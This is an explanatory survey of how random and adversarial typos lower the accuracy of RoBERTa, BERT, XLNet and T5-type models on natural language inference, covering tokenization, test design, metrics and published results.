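# Typos and misspellings in natural language inference: how much accuracy RoBERTa, T5 and similar models lose

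## Natural language inference and how models read text

Natural language inference, also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The program gives its answer as a label. The task appeals to researchers as a test of language understanding because the only hard part is working out what the two sentences mean, as Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) point out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

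RoBERTa and T5, two language models from 2019, do well at natural language inference when the spelling is right. A few wrong letters lower their accuracy, and how much depends mostly on the number of typos and whether they are random or chosen by an attacker. Typos cause errors because the model receives a misspelling like "doctro" as two fragments instead of one familiar word, while a person would still read it as "doctor".

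### One premise, three hypotheses

The standard version of the task has three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators an example covering all three. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

- "There are animals outdoors" is an **entailment**. If the premise is true, so is this.
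- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is **neutral**. It might be true, but the caption doesn't settle it.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a **contradiction**, since the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

A label can depend on a single word. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, and only the name of the ocean creates the conflict. The hypotheses in their dataset average 8.3 tokens, so one misspelled word is roughly an eighth of the sentence.

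The SNLI corpus holds 570,152 premise-hypothesis pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Individual annotators matched the majority label 89% of the time.

Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The training data covers only five of these genres (fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides). The "matched" half of the test set comes from the same five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five, which include face-to-face conversations and fundraising letters. The mismatched half therefore measures how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

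RTE, QNLI and XNLI also appear often in work on typos. RTE collects pairs from a series of annual entailment challenges. QNLI, converted from a question-answering dataset, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. Both belong to *GLUE* (2018), a widely used collection of language tasks, which merges RTE's neutral and contradiction labels into a single "not entailment" label. XNLI covers the three-label task in many languages.

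With three labels, random guessing gets about 33% of examples right. Williams and colleagues found that always giving the most common label does slightly better, with 34.3% on SNLI, 36.5% on matched MultiNLI and 35.6% on mismatched MultiNLI. A model whose accuracy has fallen to the mid-thirties is doing no better than one that ignores the text. On RTE and QNLI, which have two labels, random guessing gets 50%, so a given accuracy is less impressive there. An attacker who steers a model towards wrong labels can push its accuracy below chance, even to zero.

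A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples it labels correctly, though even unaltered examples can contain spelling errors. Williams and colleagues describe MultiNLI's hypotheses as mostly fluent and correctly spelled. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) state that spelling errors occur often in the same data, and blame both the crowdworkers and noisy source text. The first description covers only the hypotheses, while the second also covers the premises, which makes the two easier to reconcile. The effect on clean accuracy seems minor. When Naik and colleagues sorted a sample of one strong model's mistakes by cause, they attributed only 3% to bad spelling or grammar.

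### From pretraining to a label

All the models here learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to fill in parts removed from a huge amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it is then trained on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI, until it gives the right label for most of them. The model learns about words mostly during pretraining.

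BERT set the pattern for this family of models. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) summarizes BERT's pretraining and then revises it. The original procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a mask marker, leaves 10% unchanged, and swaps 10% for random tokens from the vocabulary. BERT also has to predict whether one stretch of text follows another.

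RoBERTa is BERT with improved training. Liu and colleagues dropped BERT's next-sentence prediction task, trained for longer in bigger batches, chose new positions to mask each time the model saw a passage, and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. XLNet, from the same period, predicts tokens in shuffled orders instead of using mask markers.

RoBERTa is an encoder: it turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text. To label a pair, the program joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker at the start and separators around the two sentences. Each layer then recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so by the last layer the start marker's vector carries information about both sentences. A classification layer converts that vector into a score for each label, and the model predicts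 the label with the highest score. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa as inference classifiers in this way.

T5 generates its answer as text instead of choosing from a list of scores. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, designed it to use text as both input and output for every task. An encoder processes the input, and a decoder, which is a second stack of layers, generates the answer. For MultiNLI, the input is a single string containing the name of the task, the word "premise" followed by the first sentence, and the word "hypothesis" followed by the second. In their example, the premise is "I hate pigeons", the hypothesis is "My feelings towards pigeons are filled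 with animosity", and the correct output is the word "entailment".

In principle, T5 could output text that isn't a label, such as "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues count any such output as wrong, but they never saw one from their trained models.

T5's pretraining also differs a little from BERT's. It drops 15% of the tokens, replaces each unbroken run of dropped tokens with one placeholder, and trains the model to write out the missing runs. The text comes from a 750-gigabyte web scrape that Raffel and colleagues filtered quite strictly. For example, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. None of the filters they list checks spelling.

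| Model | What it learns to do in pretraining | Tokenizer | How it gives a label | Clean accuracy, MultiNLI matched (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | Predict masked tokens | WordPiece, about 30,000 pieces | Classification layer | 86.6% |
| XLNet (large) | Predict tokens in shuffled order | SentencePiece | Classification layer | 89.8% |
| RoBERTa (large) | Predict masked tokens | Byte-level, about 50,000 pieces | Classification layer | 90.2% |
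| T5 (baseline) | Write out missing runs of tokens | SentencePiece, 32,000 pieces | Writes the label | 84.2% |

The first three accuracies come from Liu and colleagues and the last from Raffel and colleagues. They are not a ranking of designs, since the T5 row is an early baseline with 220 million parameters and T5 models go up to 11 billion. Raffel and colleagues compare this baseline with the smaller version of BERT (84.4%).

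### How a typo changes the tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into subword tokens before it reaches any of these models. The tokens are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each has a number that the model uses to look up a vector, so the model doesn't receive the letters themselves. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer words are split into several.

The vocabulary comes from statistics rather than a dictionary or grammar. RoBERTa's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from a compression algorithm in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The method first splits every word in a large text into single characters, plus a symbol for the end of the word. It counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. After some tens of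 thousands of merges, frequent words have become single symbols. The tokenizer then processes new text by splitting it into characters and applying the merges in the order it learned them.

Sennrich and colleagues give a small example with a training text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join *r* to the end-of-word symbol, *l* to *o*, *lo* to *w*, and *e* to the word-final *r*. The word "lower" was not in the training text, but the merges can still build it as *low* + *er*.

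Suppose someone hits the key next to *o* and types "liwer" instead of "lower". (This misspelling is not part of the original example.) The merges that built *low* need an *l* beside an *o*, so they no longer apply, and the word splits into *l* + *i* + *w* + *er*. One wrong letter has doubled the number of pieces and removed *low*, the piece that carried the meaning.

Real vocabularies behave the same way on a larger scale. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran the typo "doctro" through a range of tokenizers, including the GPT-2 tokenizer, whose byte-level scheme RoBERTa adopted. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) ran a similar test with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer, which repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains of the word. The remaining rows come from *From Tokens to Words* (2024) and *Adv-BERT* (2020).

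| Intended word | Typed | Pieces | Tokenizer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctro | doct + ro | GPT-2 | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| doctor | doctro | doc + tro | Multilingual BERT | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| nature | natuee | nat + ue + e | BERT | Kumar and colleagues |
| rather | rathee | rat + hee | BERT | Kumar and colleagues |
| development | develoment | de + vel + oment | Not named | *From Tokens to Words* |
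| development | develfopment | dev + elf + op + ment | Not named | *From Tokens to Words* |
| robustness | robustnesss | robust + ness + s | BERT | *Adv-BERT* |

Some typos do more damage than others. An extra *s* at the end of "robustness" leaves the stem whole, so a model has a fair chance of getting the meaning from the pieces. An extra *f* in the middle of "development" breaks up the stem and produces the piece "elf", which has nothing to do with the word's meaning.

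Some typos don't split a word into several tokens. In one of the sentences that Kumar and colleagues garbled, "and" became "abd", which is in BERT's vocabulary, so one token replaced another. A very common misspelling may also have its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues say that a tokenizer trained on web text is likely to store "teh" whole. The number of wrong characters is therefore only a rough guide to how much the model's input changes. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) present a model that reads raw bytes instead of tokens. They warn that a typo can completely change a word's tokens and lead to wrong predictions.

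### RoBERTa's vocabulary and T5's

RoBERTa's tokenizer builds its tokens by merging bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. There are only 256 possible bytes and every character consists of one or more of them, so the tokenizer can encode any input without an "unknown" token. Liu and colleagues chose this scheme for this reason, although it did slightly worse than BERT's on some tasks in their early experiments.

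T5 uses SentencePiece, a tokenizer that Kudo and Richardson (2018) built to work on raw text in any language. It treats the space as an ordinary symbol, so "Hello world." might become *Hello*, *_wor*, *ld* and a full stop, with the underscore standing for the space. SentencePiece can run byte-pair encoding, but its default is the unigram model, which does not replay merges. As *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) explains, the tokenizer considers every way to split the text into known pieces and picks the most probable one. A typo removes some of these options, and the best remaining split may have different boundaries.

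T5's vocabulary of 32,000 pieces comes from a mixture of ten parts English to one part each of German, French and Romanian. The tokenizer replaces characters outside this vocabulary with the unknown token, so the model can't tell what they were. Altıntaş and colleagues mention curly brackets as an example.

This difference hardly matters for ordinary typos. Both vocabularies include the letters of the English alphabet, so either model receives every letter of "doctro", though in unfamiliar pieces. The difference matters more when a typo introduces an unusual symbol.

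### Where misspelled text comes from in practice

Kumar and colleagues came to study noisy text because their company was building a system that screens candidates for blue-collar jobs over WhatsApp. Many of the candidates had little formal education and all of them were typing on phone keypads, so their replies were full of spelling mistakes. The researchers note that companies also feed models like BERT noisy text from emails, forum posts, automatic transcripts of speech, and scans of printed or handwritten pages. They write that cleaning the text helps but usually leaves some errors.

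Their own experiments covered sentiment and sentence similarity, not inference. The practical task closest to inference is probably claim checking, where a piece of evidence can serve as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. *Accenture at CheckThat! 2020* (2020), for example, describes a system that uses RoBERTa in this area. Claims keep their authors' spelling, while evidence from an edited source is likely to be cleaner, so the typos would tend to appear in the hypothesis.

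## Designing a typo test: which errors, how many, and where

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses to typos by misspelling some of the text in a labelled test set and comparing the model's accuracy before and after. The result depends on what kind of errors they add, how many, and which of the two sentences they alter. Two groups can both report a model's "robustness to typos" even if one changed a single letter and the other misspelled every word.

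### Which errors

The table shows seven kinds of character error that Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, used to test BERT, RoBERTa and other models. The last column gives the edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one spelling into the other.

| Error | Intended word | Altered word | Edit distance |
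|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | first | firsdt | 1 |
| Deletion | discovered | discovred | 1 |
| Keyboard-neighbour replacement | Minister | Monister | 1 |
| Swap of adjacent letters | language | lnaguage | 2 |
| Repetition | hearts | heartts | 1 |
| Letter case | octopus | OCTOPUS | 7 |
| Misspelling from a list | fluorescent | florescent | 1 |

A short program can produce the first six by picking a word at random and then a position inside it. Keyboard-neighbour replacement also needs a map of the keyboard, so that *i* can become *o* but not *z*.

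The names of these errors vary from paper to paper. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) uses "QWERTY" for an extra character from a nearby key, as in "mi9sspell", and classes it as a kind of addition. In *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020), keyboard typos replace the intended letter. Sperduti and Moreo tabulate 23 papers that use artificial misspellings, and no error type appears in all of them.

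Real misspellings are harder to collect. Sperduti and Moreo point out that they are fairly rare in ordinary text, so a researcher has to scan a lot of it to find enough. The usual shortcut is to compile a list of real misspellings from one source and insert them into clean text from another. Wikipedia's edit history is a good source because it records both the misspelling and the correction. However, this method can only misspell words on the list, so a sentence with none of those words stays clean.

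Sperduti and Moreo describe another approach, used in a question-answering study, in which people retyped the test questions and could not correct their mistakes. This produces real typos in the text the researcher wants to test, but someone has to type it all. In that study, artificial misspellings harmed performance slightly more on average than real ones.

Eger and Benz go well beyond ordinary typos, with ten error types that include removing vowels, shuffling letters, joining words, respelling words by sound and replacing letters with lookalike symbols. They tested RoBERTa on SNLI with each type. Its accuracy on clean text was 90.4%. At their lowest setting, which aims to alter 20% of the words, accuracy fell to 87.4% with phonetic respellings, 76.9% with keyboard typos and 53.1% with lookalike symbols.

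Not all of that 34-point range comes from the type of error. Eger and Benz warn that their error types aren't directly comparable, because some change one letter of a chosen word and others change several. Many of the phonetic respellings were also identical to the original word.

In older models the type of error mattered less. Naik and colleagues compared adjacent swaps with keyboard-neighbour replacements in four inference models from 2017. Three scored almost the same on both (57.8% and 57.7%, for example), while the fourth scored 43.0% with swaps and 47.7% with replacements. They expected little difference, since most of these models look up whole words and treat any misspelling as an unknown word. With RoBERTa and T5, a misspelled word is split into fragments that differ from typo to typo, so there is more reason to report each error type separately.

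### How many

Researchers set the amount of noise per sentence, per word or per character. These settings produce very different texts. Take a hypothesis of ten five-letter words, 50 letters in all:

| Setting | Expected edits | Expected words altered | Edits per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in the sentence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One typo in each of 20% of the words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deletion of each letter with 10% probability | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
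| One typo in every word | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the third row, each letter is kept with probability 0.9. A five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, so about four of the ten words lose at least one letter. Sentences average five deletions, but anything from one to nine is fairly normal.

Adding typos to each character at a fixed rate affects long words most. At a 10% rate, a three-letter word stays intact 73% of the time and a ten-letter word only 35% of the time. Long words tend to be nouns, verbs and adjectives rather than words like "the" and "of", so this method is more likely to misspell the words that carry most of the meaning.

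Studies differ in how many typos they add. Naik and colleagues put one typo in the hypothesis. Moradi and Samwald allow up to one, two, three or four per example. Eger and Benz aim to alter 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and Sperduti and Moreo cite a translation study that altered 10% of the characters. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let an attacker put one typo in every word.

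The noise level stated in a paper may differ from the amount of noise in the text. Eger and Benz's program goes through the words in random order, alters each with a set probability, and stops when it reaches the target share, so the target is a maximum. In a ten-word sentence at the 20% setting, it picks about 1.5 words on average instead of 2, and about 11% of such sentences get no typo at all. For some error types, including keyboard typos, the same percentage also controls how many letters change inside each chosen word, so going from 20% to 80% can multiply the number of altered letters by about sixteen rather than four.

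*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) reports that swapping letters in every word sometimes made the text difficult even for people. Its final test set swaps letters only in selected words of four or more letters, 7.1% of the total.

Another consideration is whether the errors look accidental. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) treats this as a separate requirement from preserving meaning. It depends on context, since an odd sentence that would pass in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. One typo in a ten-word hypothesis looks like a slip and ten do not, but a test with ten can still help find where a model fails.

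### Edit distance

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, measures different types of error on one scale. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it with a rule that works through two texts, *a* and *b*, from left to right. In this definition, *a′* and *b′* are the texts without their first characters.

- If one text is empty, d(*a*, *b*) is the length of the other.
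- If the first characters match, d(*a*, *b*) = d(*a′*, *b′*).
- Otherwise, d(*a*, *b*) = 1 + the smallest of d(*a′*, *b*), d(*a*, *b′*) and d(*a′*, *b′*). These three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement.

The first four letters of "doctor" and "doctro" match, which leaves "or" and "ro". Their first letters differ, so the rule adds 1 and compares the three options. Each option leaves one more edit, so the distance is 2.

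Under the standard definition of edit distance, swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits, even though the typist made one mistake. Jones and colleagues count a swap as one edit. A limit of "one edit" therefore allows "lnaguage" under their rule but not under the standard one, so researchers need to state which rule they use.

Edit distance is also a poor guide to how much a reader will notice. Writing "octopus" in capitals takes seven edits but leaves the word readable. Changing "now" to "not" takes only one edit and reverses the meaning of the sentence.

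The number of possible misspellings grows very quickly with the number of edits. Jones and colleagues let an attacker insert, delete, replace or swap letters once per word, provided that the first and last letters stay the same. They count 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". A word with *m* letters between its first and last has 26 × (2*m* + 1) permitted spellings, including the correct one, as long as it has no double letters. That gives 78 for "the", 182 for "movie", 78 for "was" and 390 for "miserable", which multiply to the reported total.

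By the same formula, the ten-word hypothesis above has 1,810 misspellings with exactly one typo, and about 4 × 10^22 versions if every word can have one. A random test samples a handful of these, while an attacker searches for one that the model gets wrong, using methods described in a later section.

### Where the typos go

Typo tests for inference often alter only the hypothesis. Naik and colleagues do this, and so do Abad Rocamora and colleagues on MultiNLI, RTE and QNLI. Jones and colleagues allow typos in every word of the input, including the premise.

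Whether the typos are in the premise or the hypothesis affects the result, even if the number of typos stays the same. Premises are often longer, so one typo in a premise affects a smaller share of the text, and it may be in a detail that the hypothesis doesn't mention. In a short hypothesis, nearly every content word matters to the label.

Typos also break the match between words that appear in both sentences. Naik and colleagues found that the strong model whose errors they classified relied heavily on such matches. When the sentences shared very few words, it tended to answer "neutral" where the correct label was "entailment". If "dogs" appears in the premise and "dgos" in the hypothesis, a model like this has one less match to rely on. Misspelling both sentences separately doesn't restore the match, because the program will rarely produce the same typo twice. Typos will therefore probably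 turn entailments into neutral answers more often than the reverse, which is a good reason to report accuracy for each label.

Some tests also select which words to misspell. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* focuses on words that the passage shares with the question or the answer options, since the answer usually depends on them. The equivalent for inference would be to misspell words that the premise and hypothesis share. Naik and colleagues compared typos in content words (nouns and adjectives) with typos in function words such as pronouns and articles, and found no significant difference. They tested older models, though, so the comparison would be worth repeating with RoBERTa or T5.

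The cleanest design runs the same test three times, with typos in the hypothesis, in the premise, and in both. It keeps the total number of edits equal, because otherwise the "both" condition would have more typos.

### Turning accuracies into a loss

The measures below all start from the number of premise-hypothesis pairs that the model labels correctly.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (*A*) | Pairs labelled correctly before any change ÷ all pairs |
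| Accuracy on altered text (*B*) | Pairs labelled correctly after the change ÷ all pairs |
| Drop in points | *A* − *B* |
| Relative drop | (*A* − *B*) ÷ *A* |
| Attack success rate (*S*) | Correctly labelled pairs that the attack turns into errors ÷ pairs labelled correctly before the attack |
| Robust accuracy (*R*) | Pairs labelled correctly under every permitted alteration ÷ all pairs |

In one test with random typos, covered in the next section, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.3%. This is a drop of 4.7 points, or 5.2% of its original accuracy, so RoBERTa lost about one in twenty of its correct answers. Its error rate rose from 10.0% to 14.7%, which means it made 47% more mistakes. All three figures describe the same result, but "47% more mistakes" sounds far worse than "4.7 points".

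Eger and Benz report a fourth version, accuracy on altered text divided by accuracy on clean text, which equals 1 minus the relative drop. For RoBERTa with their lightest keyboard typos, this is 76.93 ÷ 90.41 = 0.85, a relative drop of 15% and an absolute drop of 13.5 percentage points.

Papers about attacks usually give the attack success rate, which converts easily into accuracy. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those 900. It loses 360 correct answers and keeps 540, so its accuracy under attack is 54%. In general:

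accuracy under attack = *A* × (1 − *S*)

The attack success rate equals the relative drop in accuracy because the attacker leaves alone the pairs that the model already gets wrong.

With random typos the two measures can differ, because a typo sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If typos spoil 60 of the 900 correct answers and fix 13 of the 100 wrong ones, accuracy falls to 85.3%, as in the RoBERTa example, and the relative drop is again 5.2%. But the model has lost 6.7% of the answers it originally had right.

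Robust accuracy is much stricter than accuracy on random typos. Suppose that, for every pair in the test, a model mislabels just one of the 1,810 possible single-typo versions of the hypothesis. Its accuracy on random typos would be above 99.9%, but its robust accuracy would be zero.

Checking every version is usually impossible, so researchers calculate upper or lower limits on robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues explain that accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit, since a more thorough search might find errors that the attack missed. Some methods can prove that no permitted typo will change the model's answer on a given example. The share of examples that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof, called "certified accuracy", is a lower limit.

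Robustness sometimes means only that the model's answer stays the same, which is how Abad Rocamora and colleagues define it for a single text. By that definition, a model that gives the same wrong label before and after the typo counts as robust, but robust accuracy requires the label to be right.

### Checking that the correct label survives

All of these measures assume that the typo leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, the premise "The museum opened its doors an hour ago" entails the hypothesis "The museum is now open". Changing one letter turns the hypothesis into "The museum is not open", which contradicts the premise. A model that answers "contradiction" is then correct, but the test counts its answer as an error and overstates the accuracy loss.

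A typo is more likely to change the correct label in inference than in many other tasks. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, chose sentiment and paraphrase detection because they believed one or two character edits don't change the label in those tasks. An inference label can depend on a single short word, whereas a film review usually gives several hints about whether the critic liked the film.

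There are four common-sense safeguards, and each removes some realistic typos along with the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Example of a label change it catches | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| People relabel the altered pairs | Any that the readers notice | Pairs on which the readers reject the original label |
| First and last letters stay fixed | now → not | "teh", "doctro" and most typos in one- and two-letter words |
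| Words need at least four letters | man → men | Every typo in words such as "not", "no", "dog" and "the" |
| The program rejects edits that form real words | united → untied | Real slips such as "form" for "from" |

**Human relabelling** is the most direct check, but it is slow, and the result depends on what the readers see. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge 30 altered texts each, and on average the readers found 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. The sample mixed character errors with some word-level changes, such as repeated words, and none of the tasks was inference. The readers also saw the original text next to the altered one, which makes a typo much easier to decipher. If they had seen only "The museum is nof open", some might have read "now" and others "not".

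The remaining 6% matters. If typos invalidated the labels of 6% of the pairs in an inference test and the model got most of those wrong, that alone could lower accuracy by about as much as RoBERTa's 4.7 points. The true share is probably lower for a single typo, since a text can become hard to read without its label changing. Still, a small drop calls for a label check before it is attributed to the model. Naik and colleagues had people check samples from several of their other test sets, but report no such check for the one with spelling errors.

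Studies of attacks commonly **keep the first and last letters of a word fixed**. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both do this, citing psychological research in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters. The rule prevents "now" from becoming "not" but allows "man" to become "men" and "united" to become "untied". It also excludes "teh", which is probably the best-known typo in English and appears in Naik and colleagues' own examples.

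**A minimum word length** keeps typos out of short words that often decide an inference label, such as "not" and "no". Pruthi and colleagues don't alter words of fewer than four letters or very common words. In the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch", the length rule alone leaves only "pets", "sitting" and "couch" open to change. A test with this rule can't measure the effect of misspelling "not", which may be the typo that matters most in practice.

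**Rejecting typos that are real words** catches cases that the two spelling rules miss, such as "united" and "untied". It needs a large dictionary, or names and rare words will slip through. It also makes the test too easy for a model that uses a spelling checker, because it removes mistakes that a simple checker overlooks, such as "form" for "from". It doesn't remove typos like "nof", which isn't a word but could still mislead a reader.

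These rules can change the result as well as protect the labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT sentiment model under five restrictions: fixed first letters, fixed last letters, a four-letter minimum word length, one edit per word and lowercase letters only. The attack succeeded on 96.7% of examples with the restrictions and on 100% without them.

The restrictions mattered far more when a typo corrector cleaned the text before it reached BERT. With all five in place, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time. Lifting the length rule raised this only to 74.6%, and allowing repeated edits to a word raised it to 74.1%. Lifting the last-letter rule raised it to 93.9%, the first-letter rule to 98.6% and the lowercase rule to 99.2%. A defence that performs well under these restrictions may do so largely because of them.

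Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attack can alter the meaning of a single word if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. That is reasonable for sentiment analysis but riskier in inference, where one word can decide the label. For a random-typo test on inference data, the best compromise is probably to allow typos anywhere, including in short words and at word edges, and to have people relabel a sample without seeing the original.

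### Common faults in reported figures

The most common mistake is to confuse percentage points with relative drops. Eger and Benz write that one error type lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by more than 80 percentage points, but their results show a fall from 96.65% to 18.15%, which is 78.5 points, or 81% in relative terms. Sperduti and Moreo write that RoBERTa lost 33% of its accuracy on a text classification task in Moradi and Samwald's tests, but its score fell from 93.1 to 60.5, which is 32.6 points, or 35% in relative terms.

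Another problem with the second example is that its 32.6-point drop comes from common misspellings, the most harmful of the seven error types. The average drop across all seven was 17.1 points. Quoting the worst case is fine as long as the reader knows it is the worst case.

Noise in the training data can make a model look much more robust to typos than it is. When Eger and Benz fine-tuned RoBERTa on clean SNLI text, their heaviest keyboard typos cut its accuracy by 46 points, from 90.4% to 44.2%. When the fine-tuning data also included text with keyboard typos, the same typos cut accuracy by only 9 points, from 89.2% to 79.8%. Both results are valid, but only the first shows the effect of unseen noise, so a paper should always say whether the model was fine-tuned on similar typos.

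The average accuracy loss over a test set understates the loss on misspelled pairs when some pairs are unaltered. If only half of the test pairs contain a word from the misspelling list, a 4-point drop over the whole test set means an 8-point drop on the pairs that changed. Reporting the share of altered pairs and the average edit distance would solve this. According to Sperduti and Moreo, AdvGLUE, a set of attacked examples covered in a later section, lacks information on how many misspellings it contains and of what type.

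A paper's description of its test can also conflict with its reported scores. Naik and colleagues say that their main spelling test alters a random word in the hypothesis. But for all four of the 2017 models, the main scores are identical to those they list for typos in content words only and differ from those for random words, so readers can't tell which words the main test altered.

Finally, small differences are unreliable on small test sets. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use at most 1,000 examples per dataset, which is sensible when each attack has to run the model many times. At that size, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, compared with 0.7 points for the 10,000 examples in SNLI's test set. The margin on a drop in accuracy is usually narrower if the clean and altered versions come from the same examples, but a one-point gap between two models on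 1,000 pairs could easily be chance.

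## How much accuracy random typos cost RoBERTa, BERT and T5-type models

One random typo in the hypothesis lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI by four to five points. When about one letter in ten is wrong in both the premise and the hypothesis, T5-type models lose roughly 18 to 27 points. These models are old, and most of the evidence dates from 2018 to 2023, but Tang, Xia and colleagues retested RoBERTa and BERT in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) and found broadly similar losses.

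### The 2018 spelling test

Naik and colleagues ran the oldest of these experiments on the development set of MultiNLI, the labelled pairs that researchers use to check a model while they work on it. In each pair, they picked a random word in the hypothesis and either swapped two adjacent letters or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, leaving the label unchanged.

One of their printed examples doesn't fit this description and is probably a mistake, because it has "teh" in the premise and no typo in the hypothesis. Aspillaga and colleagues, who used the same files two years later, describe the typo as being in the hypothesis and give an example with it there ("He ran like an athleet").

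The test predates BERT. Its six models turn the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each and compare the two. Five of them use a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and updates a running summary. The sixth, a "bag of words", adds up the word vectors and ignores word order.

| Model | How it handles words | Clean accuracy (matched) | With one typo | Drop in points |
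|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | Whole-word vectors | 74.2% | 51.1% | 23.1 |
| Stacked BiLSTM with character input | Word vectors plus vectors built from letters | 73.7% | 68.3% | 5.4 |
| RiverCorners | Whole-word vectors, averaged at the end | 71.3% | 66.6% | 4.7 |
| InferSent | Whole-word vectors, largest values kept at the end | 70.3% | 58.3% | 12.0 |
| Simple BiLSTM | Whole-word vectors, averaged at the end | 70.2% | 65.0% | 5.2 |
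| Bag of words | Whole-word vectors, added up | 63.5% | 60.3% | 3.2 |

The stacked BiLSTM was the best model on clean text but the worst on misspelled text. It had been the top single model in a 2017 competition on MultiNLI, yet with one typo in each hypothesis it scored 9 points lower than the bag of words. It did slightly worse on the mismatched half of the data, where its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 49.8%.

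Naik and colleagues suggest two reasons why the other models lost less accuracy. The second model in the table builds part of each word's vector from its letters, so a misspelled word still resembles the correct one. RiverCorners and the simple BiLSTM don't use letters, but they average over all the words in the sentence, so one bad vector makes up only an eighth of the average in an eight-word hypothesis. The bag of words dilutes the error in much the same way.

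InferSent keeps the largest value in each position of the vectors instead of the average, which gives a single odd word more influence. That may be why it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the two models that average. Naik and colleagues attribute InferSent's loss to its reliance on word vectors, but the two averaging models also rely on them, so that can't fully explain the difference.

### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with one typo

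In 2020, Aspillaga and colleagues ran the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on this test. They fine-tuned the models on clean MultiNLI text, so the models had not been trained on the typos.

| Model | Clean, matched | One typo, matched | Drop | Clean, mismatched | One typo, mismatched | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 85.3% | 4.7 | 89.7% | 85.7% | 4.0 |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 83.5% | 5.7 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 5.4 |
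| BERT | 86.0% | 79.5% | 6.5 | 86.1% | 79.8% | 6.3 |

Aspillaga and colleagues report a loss of 2 to 5 percentage points in their discussion, but the accuracies in their table fall by 4.0 to 6.5 points. The table's figures are the better ones to use.

RoBERTa lost the least accuracy, partly because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. On the matched half, typos raised its error count by 47%, compared with 46% for BERT and 53% for XLNet. By this measure, RoBERTa is about as sensitive to typos as BERT.

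Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that these models resist typos better than the older recurrent networks, but this holds only for the stacked BiLSTM, which lost 23.1 points. The simple BiLSTM lost 5.2 points, less than either BERT or XLNet. All three newer models remain far more accurate on misspelled text because they start 16 to 20 points higher, but typos lower their accuracy by about as much as the simple BiLSTM's.

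They offer two explanations for the small losses. The first is that self-attention, in which each token's vector draws on all the others, might let the model work out a damaged word from its context. The second is that the test damages only one word. The second seems stronger, because the simple BiLSTM has no self-attention and did about as well.

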